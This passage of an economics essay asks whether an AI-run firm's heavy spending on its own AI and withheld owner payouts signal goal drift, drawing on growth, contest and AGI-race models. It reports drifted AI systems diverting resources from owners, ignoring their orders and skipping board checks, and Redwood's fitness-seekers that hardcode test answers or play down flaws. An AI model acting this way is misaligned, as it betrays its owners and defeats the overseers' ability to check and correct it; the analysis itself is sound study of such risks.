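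After ten doublings, each company has $1,024 million. If the medicine company had spent half its capital on medicine at the start, it would have bought $500,000 worth then and $512 million worth at the end, almost halving its total. The same arithmetic applies to the paperclip company, so both reinvest everything for ten years and then stop. An auditor who checked before the last day would find identical accounts, even though one company is faithful and the other has drifted.

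The example unrealistically assumes that both products need the same kind of capital until the last moment. Economists have results for more complicated cases, called turnpike theorems. Turner and colleagues mention them as earlier work on how certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. The name comes from driving. On a long journey, it is worth going out of your way to reach the fast road, staying on it for most of the distance and leaving it near your destination. Likewise, under suitable conditions, the best long-term plan for an economy stays close to the path of fastest growth for most of the time, whatever mix of goods the planner wants at the end.

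Suppose one company aims to make medicine and another aims to make paperclips, and that the laboratories or steelworks they need take two years to build. Under a ten-year plan, their budgets would differ only in the last two years, so their accounts would look alike for the first eight. Under a fifty-year plan, the accounts would look alike for 48 years, and it would take that much longer to tell from them which goal each company had.

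A real company has no fixed closing date, which is a problem for a firm that faithfully pursues its owners' goal. If a medicine company's capital keeps doubling and only the total amount of medicine it makes matters, waiting another year is always better. A company that reasons this way every year will never make any medicine, so its owners would have to set a date or condition for it to stop reinvesting.

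### Owners who can borrow against the future

Real owners may not want to wait ten years for their money, but their impatience need not change the company's investment plan. Under Fisher's separation theorem, named after the economist Irving Fisher, owners with perfect capital markets should all want the company to choose the plan with the highest present value, because they can borrow or lend to get the money when they want it.

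Suppose the freight company has $100 million. The first $60 million it invests would go to its best AI projects and return $90 million next year. The next $20 million would return $24 million, and the last $20 million would return $21 million. The company pays its owners whatever it does not invest. The table shows the value of each plan at two interest rates, in millions of dollars.

| Invested in AI | Paid out now | Returned next year | Value today at 10% interest | Value today at 40% interest |
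|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 40 | 90 | 121.8 | 104.3 |
| 80 | 20 | 114 | 123.6 | 101.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 135 | 122.7 | 96.4 |

If everyone can borrow and lend at 10%, the best plan is to invest $80 million. An owner who wants to spend everything today takes the $20 million payout and borrows $103.6 million against next year's returns. An owner who would rather wait lends out the $20 million and has $136 million next year, a little more than the $135 million from investing everything. Both owners want a self-investment share of 80%, despite their opposite tastes.

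This works only if the markets are very good. Otherwise, the owners' tastes can affect the budget again. Suppose the impatient owner can borrow only at 40%, perhaps because lenders don't trust an AI-run company to repay them. The last column then applies to that owner, whose best plan is to invest $60 million. The patient owner, who can still lend at 10%, prefers to invest $80 million.

Even with perfect markets, the theorem allows drift to affect the payout. A drifted company that wanted as much money as possible next year would also invest $80 million in its AI, but it would lend out the other $20 million instead of paying the owners. The two companies would have the same self-investment share but very different payouts. A model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares supports a similar conclusion. As Thorstad describes it, a superintelligent agent divides resources among regions of the universe,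 where they may produce more resources. It doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and it strictly prefers to do so if it can use the resources better elsewhere. A drifted AI might treat its owners' bank accounts as such a region.

### When the share measures patience

At the other extreme, suppose the owners can't borrow, lend or sell their shares, and the company is their only source of income, so they want some benefits from it every year. Economists often represent such owners with logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of what they receive in a year adds the same amount of satisfaction. Going from $1 million to $2 million adds as much satisfaction as going from $10 million to $20 million. The owners also discount future satisfaction by a factor *β* per year. If *β* is 0.8, satisfaction next year counts for 80% as much as satisfaction this year.

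Let the company start with wealth *W*, save a fraction *s* of its wealth each year, and turn every dollar it saves into *R* dollars a year later. The owners receive (1 − *s*)*W* this year and (1 − *s*)*W*(*sR*)^*t* after *t* years. Taking logarithms, discounting and adding up all the years gives their total satisfaction:

log(1 − *s*) / (1 − *β*) + *β* log(*s*) / (1 − *β*)² + terms that do not contain *s*

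The total is highest where its derivative with respect to *s* is zero:

*β* / (*s*(1 − *β*)²) = 1 / ((1 − *s*)(1 − *β*))

This simplifies to *s* = *β*, so owners with a discount factor of 0.8 want the company to save 80%. If all the savings go into the company's AI, the self-investment share also equals the discount factor.

The share does not depend on the rate of return, *R*. Faster growth increases the reward for saving, but it also makes the owners richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them. With logarithmic utility, these effects cancel exactly. In this model, the owners of a company without rivals would not want to reinvest a higher share just because returns on AI had risen. The medicine company reinvested everything because it valued the thousandth dose as much as the first, so it had no reason to spread production over the years.

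The share saved also doesn't depend on what the company is ultimately trying to produce. An AI that values paperclips instead of the owners' benefits will still save 80% if it has logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.8. A faithful company whose owners have a discount factor of 0.95 will save more than this drifted company. The share measures how much weight the company's ultimate purpose gives to the future, which can be high for good and bad purposes alike.

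The board can still use the share spent on self-improvement, because owners know roughly how patient they are. A share of 80% should alarm pensioners who told the company they needed their money within five years, if the company has no rivals that would explain the spending, but it should not alarm a foundation that plans to exist for centuries. The share is also evidence of drift if drifted AI systems are generally more patient than owners. That seems plausible, since owners grow old and have bills to pay, but nobody has measured it.

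### Drifted goals that need little investment

Some drifted AI systems may be less patient than any owner. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. Such an AI might want only a high reward for its current task. AI systems already behave in ways that look like this, such as writing the expected answers to tests directly into a program or playing down problems in their work. Redwood Research contrasts fitness-seekers with schemers, whose goals require control of the whole world's resources. Many fitness-seekers would need few resources to be satisfied and wouldn't care what happens in a few years' time.

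If the freight company's AI only wants a good mark at the next quarterly review, it has no use for an investment that pays off in five years. Its self-investment share may be low if the board rewards this quarter's profit, or high if the board rewards scores on capability tests. In either case the budget will probably look the way the board hoped. The harm is more likely to be in work that is hard to check. Redwood Research compares the output of such an AI to a Potemkin village, with an impressive front and little behind it.

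These motives may not stay modest. Redwood Research worries that one copy of an AI could pick up an ambitious goal during a difficult task and spread it to other copies through shared memory. A sufficiently capable fitness-seeker might also seize control because that is the surest way to get its reward. Another kind of fitness-seeker wants to keep being the AI that does the work, which would take more to satisfy. Redwood presents all of this as speculation about the future, but it still undermines the assumption that every drifted company wants to grow.

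Even an ambitious drifted AI might hold back from improving itself. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a more capable successor threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that very capable AI threatens people. Suppose a paperclip-making AI builds a better one with the same goal. If that goal counts only the paperclips each AI makes itself, the new AI will treat the old one as a rival for steel. Salib therefore expects AI systems of roughly human ability to prefer a pause until they know how to align their successors. Gallow's finding of a bias towards preserving one's own desires supports the first step of this argument. Salib accepts that an arms race could force AI systems to improve anyway, but thinks they could cooperate to avoid one more easily than people can.

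A faithful AI should have a similar worry, because its successor might not serve the owners. If both kinds of AI are cautious, the benchmark share falls for both and the comparison between them hardly changes. But the owners of a faithful company can hear the warning and order the investment anyway. A drifted AI with enough control could ignore such an order, and its company would then have the lower share.

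The board's calculation changes if drifted companies have different goals from one another. As in the earlier case, 95% of the 900 faithful companies, or 855, might have a high share, but because their owners are patient and not because of a race. The likelihood ratio in that case was 1 because 95% of the 100 drifted companies also had a high share. If instead half the drifted companies want growth and have a high share 95% of the time, while the other half want only good reviews and have one 35% of the time, then on average 65 drifted companies have a high share. The likelihood ratio is then 65 divided by 95, or about 0.68, and a high share lowers the chance of drift from 10% to about 7%. Among the 80 companies with a low share, 35 have drifted, or about 44%. These rates are invented, but they show how a board that investigated only heavy spenders could miss the companies most likely to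 have drifted.

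## The case that a faithful firm can keep pace and still pay its owners

Competition might explain why the freight company puts 80% of its budget into its own AI, but it is harder to explain why the owners receive almost nothing. The company could spend 80% on AI and 15% on trucks and warehouses, and still pay its owners the other 5%. If it can do that without falling far behind its rivals, competition justifies the high spending on AI but not withholding the payout.

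### What happens to the proceeds

Paul Christiano made this argument against Critch's story of the production web. He agreed that competition makes firms produce and save a great deal. In the extreme case, one could even predict that every machine would be used to invest as efficiently as possible. But that prediction doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. A faithful firm would automate as fully as its rivals, trade in the same network and produce just as efficiently. Competition rewards a firm for producing, whether or not the firm values production for its own sake.

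Christiano saw only two ways for production to become an end in itself. Someone who wanted production as a means might have delegated to an AI that wanted it for its own sake, which would be drift. Or the interaction of many firms might give rise to a new purpose that none of their AI systems held. He thought Critch had not described what such a purpose would be like or how it would arise. A chief executive that blames competition should be able to explain why it can't gather resources exactly as before and let the shareholders decide how to use them.

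Another participant objected that shareholders can lose even when their shares gain value. A company may poison the place where its shareholders live, or destroy a competitor in which they also own shares. The objection is a good reason not to treat a dividend as proof that a company is faithful, but it doesn't explain why a company would pay no dividend.

### The price of a payout

Christiano also estimated that if you save 95% and pay out the rest while most of the economy saves 99%, your share of the economy will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

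A simple model gives a similar answer. Suppose every company earns the same return on its capital, reinvests a fraction *s* of its earnings and pays out the rest. Its growth rate is then proportional to *s*. While companies that save 99% grow 10,000-fold, a company that saves *s* grows by a factor of 10,000^(*s*/0.99). The fraction of its original share that it keeps is:

10,000^(−(1 − *s*/0.99))

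At 95% this comes to 0.69, so the company loses about a third of its share. It would lose half if it saved only about 91.5%. The table tracks a company that starts with $100 million.

| Earnings saved | Fraction of original share kept | Company's final capital | Total paid to owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | $1,000 billion | $10 billion |
| 95% | 0.69 | $689 billion | $36 billion |
| 90% | 0.43 | $433 billion | $48 billion |
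| 80% | 0.17 | $171 billion | $43 billion |
| 50% | 0.01 | $10 billion | $10 billion |

Small payouts slow a company's growth much less than large ones. If a company pays out 5% of its earnings instead of 1%, its owners receive more than three times as much in total, and the company still grows almost 7,000-fold. If it pays out half, it grows so much less that its owners receive no more in total than they would at 1%. These totals don't account for when the owners receive the money or what they do with it.

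The savings in the table include spending on trucks as well as AI, so a company that saves 95% of its earnings could have a high or low self-investment share. The arithmetic shows the effect of a payout, but not how much of the remaining earnings should go into AI.

Christiano's figure of half fits if the percentages refer to a company's whole capital instead of its earnings. A company that pays out 5% of its capital each year loses about 4% of its share annually relative to one that pays out 1%, so it would lose half in about 17 years. An economy that grew 10,000-fold in that time would be growing by about 72% a year. At 10% a year, the same growth would take 97 years, and the company would keep less than 2% of its relative share. A payout set as a percentage of capital therefore reduces a company's share much less when the same total growth happens quickly.

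Owners who accept a fixed sum can do better still. Suppose the company has $100 million, earns 50% a year on it, and pays its owners a flat $2.5 million a year. At that return, $5 million of capital would cover the payments forever, so the company will do as well as if it had set aside $5 million on the first day and reinvested everything it earned on the other $95 million. It will always be at least 95% as large as an otherwise identical rival that pays nothing. If the payments rise by 10% a year, the company has to set aside $6.25 million. Christiano made the same kind of argument about whole societies, which he thought could give everyone a rapidly rising quality of life for a small fraction of their initial wealth.

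The model assumes that paying owners doesn't lower the return on what remains. This matters because returns affect a company's share more than payouts do. A company that saves 99% but earns a return one tenth lower than its rivals' keeps only 40% of its share, less than if it paid out 5% and matched their return. The freight company's AI could therefore defend paying its owners nothing if it showed that the last few per cent of spending protected the return on the rest.

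### Waiting until the race is over

Christiano cited a 2012 argument by Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, about a much larger race. Shulman imagined two civilisations that start colonising space at about the same time. The Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, but they can also expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then pursue that goal.

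Until then, the Eudaimonians' only handicap is carrying the instruction to stop. Both civilisations send out self-copying probes, which need engines, factories and enormous stores of data anyway. Shulman suggested that the extra instruction might slow the probes by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind by the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years.

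If resources were endless, even this lag would eventually be disastrous, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones. But the universe's expansion puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race ends before the lag matters. Shulman also expected error-correcting codes to protect the instruction from the mutations that drive evolution in animals. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that the strategy could work but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

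This argument helps the freight company's AI more than it helps the board. A company can stay faithful to its owners throughout the race without falling behind, but the Eudaimonians enjoy nothing until the end, so until then their accounts would look just like the Locusts'. If the owners are happy to wait, a missing payout is no evidence of drift. There is still reason to expect some payout earlier, because most owners want some of their money sooner and the savings arithmetic suggests that paying it would cost a faithful company little.

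### Who survives when savers differ

A company that saves a little less than its rivals loses ground slowly, but the losses may continue indefinitely. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, studied the long-run outcome for households that differ in patience and can't borrow against their future wages. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. In a continuous-time version of the model, the others own no capital after some finite date. If AI did all the work, the less patient households would have no wages either.

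The result depends partly on who joins the economy. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add a stream of newcomers who arrive with nothing. They find that in the long run the most patient people may own everything, as in Becker's model, or less patient people may keep some capital too.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a result about people who may also disagree about the future. It covers economies that use resources so efficiently that nobody can gain without someone else losing. Whether a person survives in the long run then depends only on how patient they are and how accurate their beliefs are. In the simplest case, each person has a survival index:

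log(discount factor) − relative entropy of their beliefs

Relative entropy measures how far someone's beliefs are from the true probabilities, and is zero if they are exactly right. Anyone with a lower index than someone else eventually vanishes, meaning their consumption shrinks towards zero. Suppose two owners bet repeatedly on a fair coin. One has a discount factor of 0.96 but thinks heads has a 60% chance, which gives an index of −0.061. The other has a discount factor of 0.95 and knows the coin is fair, which gives an index of −0.051. The first owner eventually vanishes, despite being more patient.

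Inaccurate beliefs can also help an investor survive. In their 2007 survey, Blume and Easley explain how this can happen when people can't insure against every risk. Optimists bid up the price of an asset until investors with accurate beliefs rationally save less and spend more now, and the accurate investors eventually disappear. Something similar could happen in freight if some AI systems overestimated the returns on better AI. They might outlast faithful systems that judged the returns correctly, and error would then explain the survivors' high shares without any drift.

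A faithful company could carry out its owners' wishes perfectly while its share of the market shrank towards nothing. Less patient owners end up with little because they chose to have more earlier. The decline can also be extremely slow. In the savings model, a company that saves 95% against its rivals' 99% falls to a hundredth of its original share only after the economy has grown by a factor of more than 10^49.

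Companies can also fail through bad luck. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm whose earnings vary at random and which goes bankrupt when its capital runs out. Extra capital brings diminishing returns, so a firm that maximises the present value of its dividends pays nothing until its capital reaches a critical level, and then pays out everything above that level. Because its capital never grows beyond that point, a run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. But a firm that steadily pays out less than it earns on average has some chance of surviving forever.

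That chance can be high. Take a firm with $50 million in capital whose yearly earnings average $10 million, with a standard deviation of $10 million. If its capital follows a random walk in continuous time, the standard formula for its chance of never going bankrupt is:

1 − exp(−2 × average yearly gain in capital × starting capital / yearly variance)

If the firm pays its owners $5 million a year, its chance of survival is about 99%. The chance drops to 86% at $8 million a year, and at $10 million the firm is certain to fail eventually. The firm has to keep some of its earnings to survive, but it can pay out most of them.

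This is encouraging for the freight company's owners, but the firm's earnings in the model don't depend on how much its rivals invest, so the model leaves out the threat that the AI cites. The model also suggests an innocent explanation for a missing payout, since a young company that pays nothing while it builds up its capital may be doing what its owners would want.

### Ownership after full automation

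Trammell and Patel (2025) ask in *Capital in the 22nd Century* who would own the economy if machines could do all the work. At present, capital accumulation is partly self-limiting because extra capital lowers returns and raises wages. A third hammer, for example, is little use to a worker with two hands. Once robots can replace the workers, this limit disappears. Those who start out richest, save the most and invest for long-run growth will eventually own nearly everything.

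They also expect large investors to earn higher returns than small ones, partly because the fastest-growing companies may stay private and sell shares only to big investors. This undermines the savings model's assumption of equal returns. If a 5% payout put the freight company so far behind that it earned a tenth less than its rivals throughout the race, it would keep 0.28 of its original share, compared with 0.69 if returns stayed equal.

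Trammell and Patel propose, as one remedy, making everyone spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, so that heavy savers can't outgrow the rest. US law already requires foundations to spend 5% of their assets. Trammell and Patel think returns after full automation will be so high that a 5% minimum will mean very little. Spending 5% of assets uses up half of a year's earnings when the return is 10%, but only a twentieth when it is 100%. Under a similar rule for AI-run firms, no firm would lose ground by paying its owners, since its rivals would have to pay theirs too. But Trammell and Patel warn that people might meet the minimum with spending that is really investment, such as research. A drifted firm could do the same by counting work on its own AI, so the rule would have to require payments to owners.

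In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi accepts that their conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he doubts that people would still own the capital in such a world. If AI systems can own property, he expects those that aim for the highest returns to end up owning all the capital. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a reply thezvi collects, thinks a superintelligent AI would not care about legal titles. Jan Kulveit, of *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects rapid change to create new kinds of capital that AI systems will understand better than people, reducing the human share to roughly zero.

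These doubts weaken the case for waiting. An owner who accepts a deferred payout relies on property rights lasting until the end of the race. Owners with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.95 would normally want to save 95% of their wealth each year. If they also face a 10% chance each year of losing their claim, they should save only 85.5%. A faithful AI that took this risk seriously would therefore want to pay its owners sooner. However, dividends would be a poor sign of faithfulness if AI systems owned most of the shares.

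### When keeping up is expensive

Critch worried about the early part of a fast takeoff, when AI is improving very quickly. He argued that an advantage too small to attract a regulator's attention could still add up over time, and he did not think the total would be tiny.

Christiano asked what advantage power-seeking firms would have and suggested some possibilities, including that they might save nearly all of their income, while people worldwide save only about 25%. In the savings model, a company that keeps saving 25% while its rivals switch to 100% grows tenfold in the time they grow 10,000-fold, so it keeps only a thousandth of its original share. A small payout would slow a company's growth only slightly, but owners who are used to large payouts would have to cut them quickly.

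Fixed payments are also hardest to afford at the beginning. A company that earns $50 million a year can easily pay its owners $2.5 million, but if it earned only $5 million, the same payment would take half its earnings and could leave it half the size it would otherwise reach. Critch's point about timing is therefore fair for an AI-run firm that is still small.

But in Critch's own account of the automated chief executive, the main disadvantage is the time it spends checking decisions with the board. If these checks made a company grow 30% more slowly than its rivals, it would keep about 6% of its original share by the time they had grown 10,000-fold. A company that paid out 5% of its earnings but skipped the checks would keep 69%. Critch's argument is therefore a much stronger justification for not consulting owners than for not paying them.

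### Rivals that only want to grow

In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can survive competition even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want. He thought coordination could prevent many wasteful races, because every side would prefer to slow down. Even an AI that only wanted paperclips would rather not burn a galaxy to travel slightly faster, since it could turn the galaxy into paperclips. A locust, which has no other use for the galaxy, would burn it for a 1% gain in speed, so it has no reason to sign an agreement to stop. Anyone who does have another use for the galaxy would lose too much by copying the locust.

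The nearest thing in freight might be a drifted company that cares only about its size. It could carry goods below cost to win customers and never try to make the money back. A faithful company could match those prices for a while, but its owners would eventually want a profit. The drifted company's losses on deliveries, however, would leave it with less to spend on better AI.

Carlsmith listed other advantages a rival might have. It might be willing to lie or steal, or it might not consider the harm it does. It might also save money by not caring whether its successors share its values. A freight company, for example, could spend money on making its next AI more capable instead of on keeping it loyal. This cost of staying faithful is separate from the payout to owners, and the savings arithmetic doesn't include it.

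Carlsmith admitted that his argument was slightly unfair, because he could pick the rival from all possible value systems. The argument does not settle whether anything like a locust will ever appear, though he thought competition would make one more likely by rewarding those who value growth for its own sake. He concluded that the best futures would probably require strict limits on this kind of competition, but he also found the power needed to enforce them frightening.

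Locusts would be less dangerous if defence is easier than attack. One commenter on the talk put the chance of this at about 80% for conflicts in space, and estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith was wary of confidence about how wars in space would go. But if defence is easier, a slower civilisation can keep what it already has and loses only some of what nobody has claimed yet.

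Markets also differ in how easily a firm can defend its position. A freight company with long contracts and its own depots could fall to 69% of its former market share and still have a sound business. If its customers could switch overnight to a rival with slightly better AI, it might lose most of them by falling even a little behind, and a 5% payout would be much riskier than it appears from the savings arithmetic.

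## How large a share does a race require?

The freight company's AI could defend spending 80% on self-improvement by showing that a faithful firm with the same rivals would spend about the same share. Nobody has measured this benchmark share for AI-run firms, but economic models can show what would make it high or low.

### One firm without rivals

The simplest model is only an illustration. A firm divides its budget between improving its AI and serving customers, which in freight includes the trucks. Let *R* be the share it spends on improvement and *I* the share it spends on service, so that *I* = 1 − *R*. The value of its output is:

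*R*^*a* × *I*

The exponent *a* measures how strongly better AI raises the value of each dollar spent on service. A firm that spends everything on its AI produces nothing, because it has no trucks. To find the best split, take the logarithm, *a* log(*R*) + log(1 − *R*), and set its derivative to zero:

*a* / *R* = 1 / (1 − *R*)

This gives *R* = *a* / (1 + *a*). The last column of the table shows how much a firm would produce if it spent 80% regardless.

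| *a* | Effect of doubling *R* on the value of each dollar of service | Best share for improvement | Output at 80%, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 33% | 46% |
| 1 | 2 times | 50% | 64% |
| 3 | 8 times | 75% | 97% |
| 4 | 16 times | 80% | 100% |
| 9 | 512 times | 90% | 69% |

An 80% share is right only if output rises very steeply as AI improves. But output changes little near the best split, so a board can infer little from a moderate difference. When *a* is 1, a firm that spends 60% on self-improvement instead of 50% loses only 4% of its output.

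The model also leaves out payouts to the firm's owners. If the owners first take a tenth of the firm's resources, and the best split puts 50% of the rest into self-investment, the self-investment share is 45% of the total.

### What rivals change

Adding rivals need not change how a firm splits its spending between self-improvement and service. If customers divide their business according to each firm's output, a firm still does best by maximizing its output, whether it has one rival or twenty. Competition raises the share spent on self-improvement only if it makes better AI more valuable relative to service, or if it leaves less for the owners.

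The standard model of the second effect is a contest named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Several firms compete for a prize worth *V*, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. The same formula describes a market divided in proportion to spending. If a firm spends *x* and its rivals spend *Y* in total, its profit is *Vx* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x*. Another dollar of spending stops being worthwhile when *VY* / (*x* + *Y*)² = 1. With *n* identical firms, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, so each firm spends (*n* − 1)*V* / *n*² and together they spend (*n* − 1)*V* / *n*.

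For a market worth $100 million a year, the results in millions of dollars are:

| Firms | Each firm's revenue | Each firm spends | All firms spend | Left for each firm's owners | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 4 | 25 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 90% |

Each firm spends less as rivals are added, because each dollar it spends does less to change who wins. In *The theory of contests*, a survey of such models, Corchón proves this for a much wider class of contests. But revenue per firm falls faster than spending does, so each firm spends a larger share of its revenue on AI even though it spends less in total.

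The table leaves out the cost of trucks and warehouses. If they take half of revenue, the firms compete for only the other half, and five firms would each spend 40% of revenue on AI. If they take 18% and there are 41 equal firms, each would spend 80% of its revenue on AI and have 2% left for its owners. These figures nearly match the freight company's accounts, so the model can produce such accounts without any drift, but only in a market where no firm dominates and each firm's market share depends entirely on its AI spending.

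The contest also assumes that a firm which spends twice as much as a rival is twice as likely to win. In Corchón's general formula, spending is proportional to how responsive the prize is to spending, so halving that responsiveness halves every firm's spending. Greater responsiveness increases spending, up to a limit. *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) proves that in very responsive contests, where firms have to vary their spending unpredictably, firms in equilibrium never spend more than the prize on average. If an AI-run firm kept spending more than it could hope to win, this kind of race would not explain it.

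### Why more firms can mean more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match people at a wide range of thinking tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. The more firms there are, the larger the share each spends on speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

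Adding rivals lowers each firm's spending in the Tullock contest but raises the share spent on speed in the Chicago model. The difference comes mainly from what a firm gives up by spending more. A firm in the Tullock contest gives up cash it could otherwise keep whether it won or lost. In the Chicago model, a firm divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, so spending more on speed leaves less for safety.

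A stripped-down contest, much simpler than the Chicago model, shows why this matters. Suppose each firm has a fixed budget and spends a share *R* of it on speed. The rest makes its product safer or more useful, which pays only if the firm wins. Its expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by 1 − *R*. With *n* identical firms, each does best to choose:

*R* = (*n* − 1) / (2*n* − 1)

The share is 33% with two firms and 43% with four. Extra rivals make a firm less likely to win, which lowers the value of preparing for victory but not the value of cash in the bank. However many rivals there are, the share in this contest never passes 50%.

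Polborn, one of the three researchers behind the Chicago model, had earlier reached the opposite result about the number of firms. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each competitor chooses how few restrictions to put on a dangerous technology. Loosening them makes the technology stronger in a Tullock contest, and the loosest set determines the risk to everybody. The benefit of being slightly more reckless depends on (*n* − 1) / *n*², where *n* is the number of competitors. This falls as competitors are added, while the harm from being wiped out stays the same. Two is therefore the most dangerous number of competitors, provided the prize is small compared with the harm. By his formula, four would be more reckless than two if the prize were more than twice as large as the harm.

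Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which two AI companies would each spend 11% of their compute on capability research, three would each spend 50%, and four or five would each spend 95%, the most the model allows. The 50% is an assumption, because Gan chose how decisive the contest is to produce that figure. The shares are sensitive to this choice. With three companies, a contest half as decisive lowers the share to 8%, and one twice as decisive raises it to 95%. The effect of adding companies also depends on the assumption that more companies don't increase the total danger if each spends the same share as before. If each new company adds its own danger instead, the share can fall as companies join.

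A freight company's board can learn little from these models about the level of its spending. In Gan's model, compute that serves customers earns the company nothing, and in the Chicago model speed trades off only against safety. The freight company's AI, however, has to justify spending money on itself that could have bought trucks. The models do still show that the board can't work out the benchmark share from the number of rivals alone, because it also needs to know what the firm would otherwise do with the money.

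### Patent races and the inverted U

Economists had the same disagreement more than forty years ago, over models of firms racing for a patent. Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, assumed that each firm pays for its research at the start. A larger payment makes an early discovery more likely but never certain, and the first firm to succeed takes everything. In this model, each firm invests less when it has more rivals, but still more than would be best for society. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, assumed instead that firms spend at a steady rate until one succeeds. Under that assumption, each firm spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals.

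An example shows how both can be right. Suppose the prize is $100 million, quadrupling research spending doubles the chance of success at any moment, and nobody discounts the future. If firms pay at the start, each invests $12.5 million when there are two firms and $9.4 million when there are four. If they pay as they go, going from two firms to four raises each firm's rate of spending by 65%. But the race lasts about 39% as long, so each firm's expected total falls from $16.7 million to $10.7 million.

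The 65% rise makes sense for a faithful firm as long as the race is short, though a board that saw it in the annual accounts might think the firm was out of control. If the freight company's AI has been saying for ten years that the race is nearly won, this model no longer justifies the spending.

Both models start with firms that are level. Aghion and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*, allowed some firms to be ahead of others. When firms are level, fiercer competition cuts the profit they earn without innovating, so they innovate more to get ahead of one another. It discourages firms that have fallen behind, because it lowers the profit they would earn by catching up. As competition increases, more industries have a leader and laggards, and the discouraging effect dominates. In British data from 1973 to 1994, patents, weighted by how often later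 patents cited them, first rose with competition and then fell.

Patents measure what research produces, so the study can't show what share of its budget a firm should spend on it. But it gives the board a reason to ask whether the freight company is level with its rivals or behind them. "We had to keep up" is a good explanation for heavy spending by a firm that is level with its rivals, but a weaker one for a firm that is years behind in a market with almost no profit left.

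### Two estimates for AI companies

For companies that build AI models, two lines of reasoning put the benchmark near half. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from the fact that a developer can often get the same performance by using more compute either to train the model or to run it for users, which is called inference. A developer might train a small model for longer so that it takes less compute to run, or have a weaker model try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Using ten times as much compute for training cuts inference compute by roughly a factor of ten.

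Suppose a company spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If it trains with 10 units instead, it needs only 10 for inference. Users notice no difference, and total compute falls from 101 units to 20. No further trade of this kind would lower the total, so an equal split uses the least compute.

More generally, if multiplying training compute by 10^β divides inference compute by 10^α, the cheapest plan spends a fraction α / (α + β) on training. This is the formula from the one-firm model, with α / β in place of *a*. The two match because, if running twice as many copies of a model doubles output, this exchange rate implies that output is proportional to inference compute times a power of training compute. Epoch AI showed this in another analysis and put the power at around 1.

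An 80% share for training would need a power of 4. Ten times as much training would then have to cut inference by a factor of 10,000, which is far from what Epoch AI's evidence shows. Epoch AI's main doubt is whether developers can keep reducing inference by training more. If they have already used every known way of saving inference, it could dominate spending even if they would rather spend the money on training.

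Racing does not obviously undermine this argument. If rivals force a company to replace its model every six months instead of every year, each model serves half as many requests, but an equal split is still cheapest for each model. The same is true if rivals force it to offer a better model. The argument's weakness is that it leaves out experiments, which count toward the self-investment share along with the training of models that customers eventually use. A company that spent $1 on inference, $1 on training its products and $3 on experiments would have an 80% share and still satisfy Epoch AI's rule. Competition could increase spending on experiments, which the rule does not limit.

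Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used a different argument to arrive at half of compute going to training, in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He argued that an AI company that spent all its compute on training would have no revenue, so it couldn't raise money or buy compute for the following year. A company that trained nothing would fall behind and lose its customers. He took 50% as a "stylized fact" for the balance between the two, adding that it was not exactly Anthropic's target.

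In his example, an AI company pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of the compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half goes to training. The company's profit is therefore $50 billion. If it paid that profit to its owners, its total outlay would be $150 billion, and its self-investment share would be a third.

Amodei would stop near half because of diminishing returns. Capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, so going from 50% to 70% makes the model only 1.4 times as large, and the extra $20 billion might do more good spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers. Patel objected that if AI is progressing quickly, a company should spend more than half and forgo the profit. Amodei stressed that he was talking about returns once a company is already spending $50 billion a year. Patel answered that even diminishing returns on a genius could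 be quite high.

Logarithmic returns alone do not make half the best share, because the best share also depends on what customers will pay for capability. If ten times the training compute makes each unit of service ten times as valuable, then *a* is 1 and the best share is half. If it makes service only about three times as valuable, the best share is a third. For the best share to be 80%, it would have to make service 10,000 times as valuable. Patel's objection is, in effect, that the next step in capability might be worth far more to customers than the last one. Nobody can rule that out, and Amodei has an obvious interest in an account in which AI companies end up profitable.

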